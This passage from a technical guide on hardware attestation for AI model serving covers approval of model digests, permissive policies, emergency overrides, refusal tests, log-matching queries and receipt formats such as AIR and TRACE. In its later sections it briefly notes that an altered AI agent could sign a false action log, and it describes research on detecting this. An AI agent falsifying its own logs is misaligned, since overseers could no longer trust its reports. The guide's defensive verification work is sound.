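A similar mistake can happen with models. Suppose the deployment system starts machines with a new model at 14:00, but the release team won't approve its digest until 15:00. The new machines get no tokens. If the system has already shut down the old ones, customers lose account support for an hour. Somebody may then approve the digest that the refused machines reported, which skips the signature and the tests. The right fix is to restore the old release and finish the approval properly.

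This order avoids the problem for both models and firmware:

1. Approve the new value alongside the old one, and set a date for withdrawing the old one.
2. Deploy to one machine, then to a few, then to the rest.
3. Confirm that every machine has received a token with the new value and that none still reports the old one.
4. Withdraw the old value from the verifier's list and the key broker's policy.

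Withdrawing the old value before step 3 locks out every machine that hasn't updated. Operators are more likely to forget to withdraw it at all (step 4), because nothing breaks until an attacker reinstalls the old version and exploits its known flaw. AMD, for example, has published a fix for a flaw that could let an attacker load malicious microcode and defeat a confidential VM's protection. The VM can check that the fix is active, but this helps only if the verifier refuses machines without the fix.

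Some settings make it harder to withdraw trust from old keys and images. Anjuna's verifier has a built-in list of trusted Azure keys, and any keys an operator adds do not replace those already on the list. On Google's Confidential Space, an operator whose image has lost its `STABLE` attribute could restore service by requiring `USABLE` instead. That would admit unsupported images more than six months old, so the operator should move to a newer image.

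The release team may still want one earlier model ready in case the new one fails. That's reasonable if the earlier model has no known fault, but software with a known security flaw should never stay approved as a fallback.

### When clocks disagree

Tokens contain times, so a service whose clock is wrong can accept or refuse them in error. Google's attestation tokens, for example, include a start time, before which nobody may process them, and an expiry time. Suppose a service checks such tokens with a clock three minutes slow and a tolerance of one minute. It refuses each new token for the first two minutes and accepts it for four minutes after it expires. Operators can recognise this fault because new tokens fail while slightly older ones work.

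The operator should synchronise every machine with an authenticated time source and raise an alarm if two clocks differ by more than a few seconds. Increasing the tolerance to an hour would also stop the errors, but in the example it would let a withdrawn model read customer records for up to 75 minutes instead of 16.

### Settings that accept too much

In report-only mode, a policy logs the requests it would refuse but grants them anyway. This is useful for trying out a new rule, but it's easy to forget to turn it off afterwards. Every machine then keeps getting tokens while the log fills with warnings, which somebody may silence as noise. It's safer to keep the old rule in force during the trial and set an end date. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot guide* describes a good alternative, in which Azure Attestation tests real evidence against a draft policy but returns an unsecured token, which an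 issuer that checks signatures will reject.

An empty list of reference values can be just as permissive, depending on how the programmer wrote the check:

```
if approved_values and measurement not in approved_values:
    refuse()
```

The programmer probably meant to avoid an error when the list is missing. But an empty list makes the first condition, `approved_values`, false, so the program never refuses anything. Without `approved_values and`, the program would refuse every machine when the list is empty. A wildcard such as `sha256:*` also lets every machine through because it matches every digest, and somebody might add one to get through a difficult deployment. The policy system should refuse to save blank values and wildcards.

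Red Hat's *配置信任值、策略和 secret*, a Chinese-language guide to the Confidential Containers key broker, tells users to leave the list of trusted digests empty if they don't need it. This is risky because the broker's default policy releases secrets to any real TEE.

Other defaults can also be unsafe. Red Hat's *Deploying Confidential Containers on Azure* says that Secure Boot is off by default and calls this a security risk. A strict attestation policy also needs protection from unauthorized changes. Before version 0.15.0, the same broker didn't check that someone replacing the policy was an administrator, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025).

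### An emergency override

Sometimes an operator knows exactly why a check is failing but can't wait for the repair. Without an official override, staff will probably improvise one. Anjuna's verifier has a fairly good example of an override, which lets an operator suspend the revocation check while every other check on the certificate chain continues. The suspension ends automatically after at most a week, and the verifier logs a warning at every attestation until then.

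A week is too long for customer records, and repeating the command starts a new period, so one determined person could keep the check off indefinitely. The example's override would be stricter:

```
suspend:   revocation list age
chips:     3f9a…
service:   customer-records
lasts:     2 hours
approval:  any 2 of 5 named people
```

Extending the override requires two new approvals. Tokens still last ten minutes, so with a minute of clock tolerance, access under the override ends at most 11 minutes after the override does. The log should record who approved the override, why, and which machines received tokens. Once a current revocation list arrives, the verifier can check those machines' evidence again.

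No override should cover the checks on the model digest, launch measurement or debug mode, because the issuer uses them to establish what kind of workload is getting access. The key broker should have no override at all, because a key released by mistake can't be recalled.

The override also has to work during an outage. On 22 December 2025, some Microsoft customers had trouble for more than ten hours with the service that lets staff temporarily activate powerful permissions. An override that depended on such a permission might have failed when someone needed it. The example's verifier should therefore store the five people's public keys and check the two signatures itself.

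### From symptom to cause

Many of these faults look the same from the token issuer's side. Entries marked "reasoned" follow from how the checks work, and the rest match a published incident, advisory or guide.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All VMs on one host stop producing evidence | A program on the host has failed | Phala Network |
| Token requests keep failing after another outage ends | Retries are overwhelming the issuer | Microsoft |
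| "No CRL is cached" or "cached CRL is stale" | The revocation list is missing or too old | Anjuna |
| An error says that a certificate's validity has expired | Old collateral in a cache | Curtis |
| "Measurement did not match" on many machines at once | A firmware or image update | enclaive |
| The same error on one machine only | A missed update, or altered software | Reasoned |
| GPU measurements fail with an old driver | Repaired GPU memory | NVIDIA |
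| Only GPU measurement 9 fails, after a reboot | A known fault on Google's cloud | lripoll96 |
| Only newly deployed machines fail, with an unknown digest | Nobody has approved the new model | Reasoned |
| New tokens fail, then start to work | Clocks disagree | Reasoned |
| The log shows refusals, but every machine gets a token | A policy in report-only mode | Reasoned |
| A test machine with the wrong weights gets a token | An empty list, a wildcard or a permissive default | Reasoned |

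## Testing refusal and keeping records

Whoever approves the finished system needs to see bad requests fail on real machines. They learn little from watching an approved machine get a token, because the service would work just as well for its customers with every check switched off. They also need records that would let them find a wrongly issued token later.

### Nine tests that should end in refusal

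Each test starts from a request that succeeds and changes one thing. The suite should specify the expected error as well as the refusal. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, an IETF draft on signed records of AI answers, does this by pairing invalid test records with error codes such as `SIG_FAILED`. With invented log entries in the same style, the example's suite is:

| Test | What should refuse | Log entry expected |
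|---|---|---|
| One changed byte in a weight file | The start-up program on the serving machine | `MODEL_HASH_MISMATCH`, with the file's name |
| A missing file | The start-up program | `FILE_MISSING`, with the file's name |
| Last month's model, now withdrawn | The verifier | `DIGEST_NOT_APPROVED` |
| A server image with one extra file | The verifier | `LAUNCH_MEASUREMENT_MISMATCH` |
| Debug mode on | The verifier | `DEBUG_ENABLED` |
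| A nonce used twice | The verifier | `NONCE_REUSED` |
| A token presented without its key | The records service | `PROOF_MISSING`, with a 401 error |
| GPU evidence from another machine | The verifier | `GPU_REPORT_MISMATCH` |
| The verifier switched off | The token issuer | `VERIFIER_UNREACHABLE` |

If the machine uses dm-verity, the kernel refuses the changed byte instead, and the log shows an input/output error.

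The log entry matters because a request can fail for the wrong reason. If the tester damages the header of a weight file, the model server can't read the file and crashes, so the test seems to pass even if nothing checks the hash. Changing the lowest bit of one weight in the middle of the file is a better test, because the model would still run normally and only the hash check can stop it. For the missing-file test, the tester should remove `chat_template.jinja`, since the server may well start without it but would crash without file 17.

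Other tests need similar care. The tester has to repeat the nonce within a minute, because after that it expires anyway. The other machine's GPU has to sign the current nonce, or the verifier may reject the report as old. To test the withdrawn model, the start-up program's settings have to specify last month's digest, or the program stops before the verifier receives any evidence.

The tester must also confirm that no token or customer data came back, because a system can log a failure correctly and still proceed. When auditors altered a file in WhatsApp's VM, the check printed an error but the service started anyway. *cMCP*, the documentation for an open-source gateway that checks an AI agent's calls to outside tools, describes an advisory mode that only reports and a silent mode that neither logs nor blocks anything.

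By default, the same gateway looks for AMD, Intel and TPM hardware in turn and falls back to software if it finds none. For a tenth test, the tester should therefore send a request from an ordinary VM without a TEE. The verifier should refuse the request because the evidence has no hardware signature.

The tester should also send the unchanged request before and after each test, since an issuer that refused every request would pass most of the tests. The test machines should have access only to made-up records in case a test wrongly succeeds. Switching off the verifier for three minutes shouldn't disturb the production machines, which renew their ten-minute tokens every five minutes. The person approving the work can make the tests harder to stage by choosing on the day which file and which byte to change.

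### What synthetic evidence can test

When two components make the same check, the first keeps the second from being tested. In the example, the verifier and the issuer both reject used nonces, but the verifier normally refuses the request first. To test the issuer's check, the tester needs a stand-in verifier that approves everything.

Developers can fake the hardware's evidence too. They write a report by hand, sign it with a test key and configure a test copy of the verifier to trust that key. The tests then run in seconds on a laptop, so developers can run them after every code change. The tests can also cover cases that are hard to arrange with a real chip, such as a revoked certificate.

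However, the developer decides what a synthetic report contains. To simulate a changed server image, the developer enters a different launch measurement, and the verifier rejects it. On a real machine, the measurement changes only if it covers the part of the image that changed. WhatsApp's launch measurement originally didn't cover a settings file that could make the VM run extra code. A synthetic test of that file would have passed because the verifier would have rejected the made-up measurement, but a real machine with an altered file would have produced the approved one. For the same reason, the Weight Custody Manifest's 91 synthetic test cases are weak evidence about real machines.

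Testing a verifier on recorded evidence from real hardware is a useful middle step. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, reports that the gateway's developers checked its AMD and Intel verifiers against two genuine reports, one from an Azure machine and one from Google Cloud. They had not yet done so for TPMs. This kind of test shows that the verifier can read real evidence, but not that the operator's own machine would report a change. The approver should therefore ask for all nine tests to be run on the hardware that will run the service, and repeated whenever the VM image, firmware or policy changes.

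An AI agent can keep a signed log of its actions, but an altered agent could sign a false log. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) proposes tying each logged outcome to evidence about the machine. The paper first appeared in June 2026 and has since been revised.

Sokolov ran a software imitation of a TPM on one workstation. A simulated boot extended four of its registers, one of which represented the model. The TPM then signed a statement containing the registers, a hash of the logged outcome and a nonce. A simple program acting as the verifier gave these results:

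| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct registers and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different value in the model's register | Contested: the signature is valid but the register doesn't match |
| An old statement sent in response to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with a genuine statement | Rejected |

All four results were as intended, but the experiment didn't involve a model. The model's register held a tagged digest (a labelled placeholder) instead of a hash of model files, and the "swapped model" was a different placeholder. The experiment therefore shows that the verifier can detect a changed register, but it doesn't test whether a machine would hash 140 GB of weights correctly or whether one changed byte would alter the register.

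Sokolov acknowledges this and the other limits. The stand-in verifier didn't check a manufacturer's certificates, and the agent's log was synthetic. All the logged actions were authorised, so the experiment never combined an unauthorised action with good or bad hardware evidence. The code is available only on request. Sokolov's next step is a study with real hardware, a full verifier and a model that the machine actually measures.

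### Matching every token to an appraisal

Even a test suite run on real hardware covers only the day it is run, because somebody could loosen a rule the next morning. The operator therefore needs to check continuously that every issued token has a matching passing appraisal by the verifier, and to count those that don't. There is little established practice to copy. *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, says that continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined".

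The issuer should record the nonce and the hash of the public key with each token, and the verifier should record the same values with each appraisal. A database query can then count the unmatched tokens:

```
SELECT count(*) FROM tokens t
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM appraisals a
  WHERE a.result = 'pass'
    AND a.nonce = t.nonce
    AND a.key_hash = t.key_hash
    AND a.model_digest = t.model_digest
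    AND a.time BETWEEN t.issued_at - interval '1 minute'
                   AND t.issued_at + interval '5 seconds');
```

The five seconds allow for small differences between the two clocks. A second query should look for tokens that share a nonce, because each appraisal in the example permits only one token.

Suppose the operator has four serving machines, and each sends new evidence and renews its token every five minutes:

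4 machines × (1,440 minutes ÷ 5) = 1,152 tokens a day

One day's logs, leaving out the test machines, might give these counts:

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Tokens issued | 1,152 |
| Passing appraisals | 1,155 |
| Tokens with a matching appraisal | 1,149 |
| **Tokens without one** | **3** |
| Passing appraisals without a token | 6 |

Three tokens have no matching appraisal, and there should be none. Comparing totals doesn't reveal the problem because there are more passing appraisals than tokens. An alarm set at 1% would also miss it because the three tokens make up only 0.26% of the day's tokens, so a single unmatched token should start an investigation.

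The times when the three tokens were issued may help identify the cause. If the issuer signed all three while the verifier was restarting, it probably failed open. Alternatively, the verifier may have approved the machines and then lost part of its log, which the operator can check by looking for other gaps in the log around that time. The six appraisals without tokens are less worrying. The issuer may have refused those requests under its own policy, or the connection may have broken before it issued a token.

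An attacker who stole the issuer's signing key could create tokens that never appear in the issuer's log. To catch these, the operator should also start from the records service's log, look up each accepted token's `jti` in the issuer's log, and find the appraisal. This check also reveals requests that used an old service-account key or another issuer. Each service should send its log straight to storage that the administrators of the other services can't edit.

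Tokens issued under an emergency override need a separate count, because their appraisals skipped a check. An hourly query seems reasonable for the example. A ten-minute token may have expired by then, so the query can't prevent the first wrongful access, but it can stop a fault from continuing for months.

### Records that outsiders can check

These logs help the operator, but customers and regulators have less reason to trust them because the operator could edit them before handing them over. In the proposal for auditing AI-assisted grant decisions, Bicakci suggests that the agency publish its approved hashes in a public log when it adopts them, so it can't later change which model counted as approved. The agency would also add a signed record of each evaluation to an append-only log, where anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry.

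The operator in the example could publish a hash of each day's logs without revealing customer data. It should also keep the raw evidence and the certificates, revocation lists and reference values in force that day, because an outsider who checks the evidence a year later will need them. The processor's reports are about one kilobyte each, so a day's 1,152 reports take up a little over 1 MB, plus the space for the GPU evidence.

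### Attested Inference Receipts

An Attested Inference Receipt is a signed record of one answer from a model running in a TEE. In Tsyrulnikov's draft, last revised on 5 July 2026, it contains four SHA-256 hashes:

| What the server hashes | What an outsider compares the hash with |
|---|---|
| The model's files | The approved model digest |
| The request | The question the customer sent |
| The response | The answer the customer received |
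| The platform's evidence | The evidence itself, which the outsider has to obtain separately |

The receipt also contains the platform's measurements, the time, the model's name and details such as how long the answer took. The server signs all of this with a key it uses only for receipts. A typical receipt is under one kilobyte. The draft allows the model's hash to come from a manifest, as in the example.

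A valid receipt doesn't prove that a TEE was involved. Anyone can create a key on a laptop and sign a receipt containing the approved digest and measurements. An outsider, or a verifier they trust, therefore has to appraise the platform's evidence as well, much as the example's verifier does. Three further checks tie the receipt to that evidence:

1. The hash in the receipt matches the evidence.
2. The evidence contains the key that signed the receipt.
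3. The measurements in the receipt match those in the evidence, and none of the important ones is missing.

Missing measurements matter because the draft lets an Intel receipt leave out two runtime registers, which may be the ones that identify the serving program. Any program can write "production" in the `security_mode` field, so the checker can use that field only to reject receipts marked "evaluation".

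Even after a full appraisal, the evidence usually dates from start-up, so it doesn't show when the model produced the answer. An operator can also withhold an embarrassing receipt without the outsider noticing. The draft therefore suggests adding an outside log or sequencing service, but it doesn't define one. Receipts can also leak information. If a customer's question has only a few likely wordings, someone who sees the receipt can hash each one and see which one matches. Adding a secret value before hashing prevents this, but the customer then needs that value to check the receipt.

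The example's AMD machine can't use the current draft, which covers only AWS Nitro Enclaves and Intel TDX. The draft also excludes GPU evidence, so a receipt from a machine with a confidential GPU doesn't show that the GPU's protection was on. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, tested its software on Nitro and TDX in February 2026, but so far the full check works only on Nitro. On TDX, the receipt refers to one piece of evidence but the signing key is in another, so the draft treats the receipt as a signed log entry, not as proof of a TEE.

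### TRACE

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a format for recording what an AI agent did and under which rules. OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would provide neutral governance for TRACE and that CoSAI would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later added a correction to *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), saying that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of CoSAI from their statements. It is now unclear who will host the technical work.

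The example record in *TRACE v0.1* contains a digest of the weights, a measurement of the TEE, hashes of the agent's policy and tool calls, and a link to a public log. Unlike an Attested Inference Receipt, it also includes the verifier's conclusion, such as `affirming`, and the verifier's address. An outsider must still either trust that verifier or obtain the evidence and repeat the appraisal. The record also has a field for whether the policy was in force, and an outsider should reject any value except `enforce`.

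TRACE supports AMD SEV-SNP, so the example's machine could use it. TRACE's reference software, the cMCP gateway, sits between the agent and its tools. Siddique, who works at OPAQUE, says the gateway's records currently cover which tools the agent called, what the policy decided and which policy the gateway loaded. The gateway doesn't appear to load or hash the model, so a weights digest in its record would be only as reliable as the program that supplied it. In the example, the digest would have to come from the serving machine's own evidence.

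By default, the gateway produces one signed record per session, though the operator can choose one per tool call. Siddique wrote in July that work on adding each record to a public log was still in progress. Version 0.1 of TRACE is a developer preview whose format may change, so the operator should keep the raw evidence even if it adopts the format.
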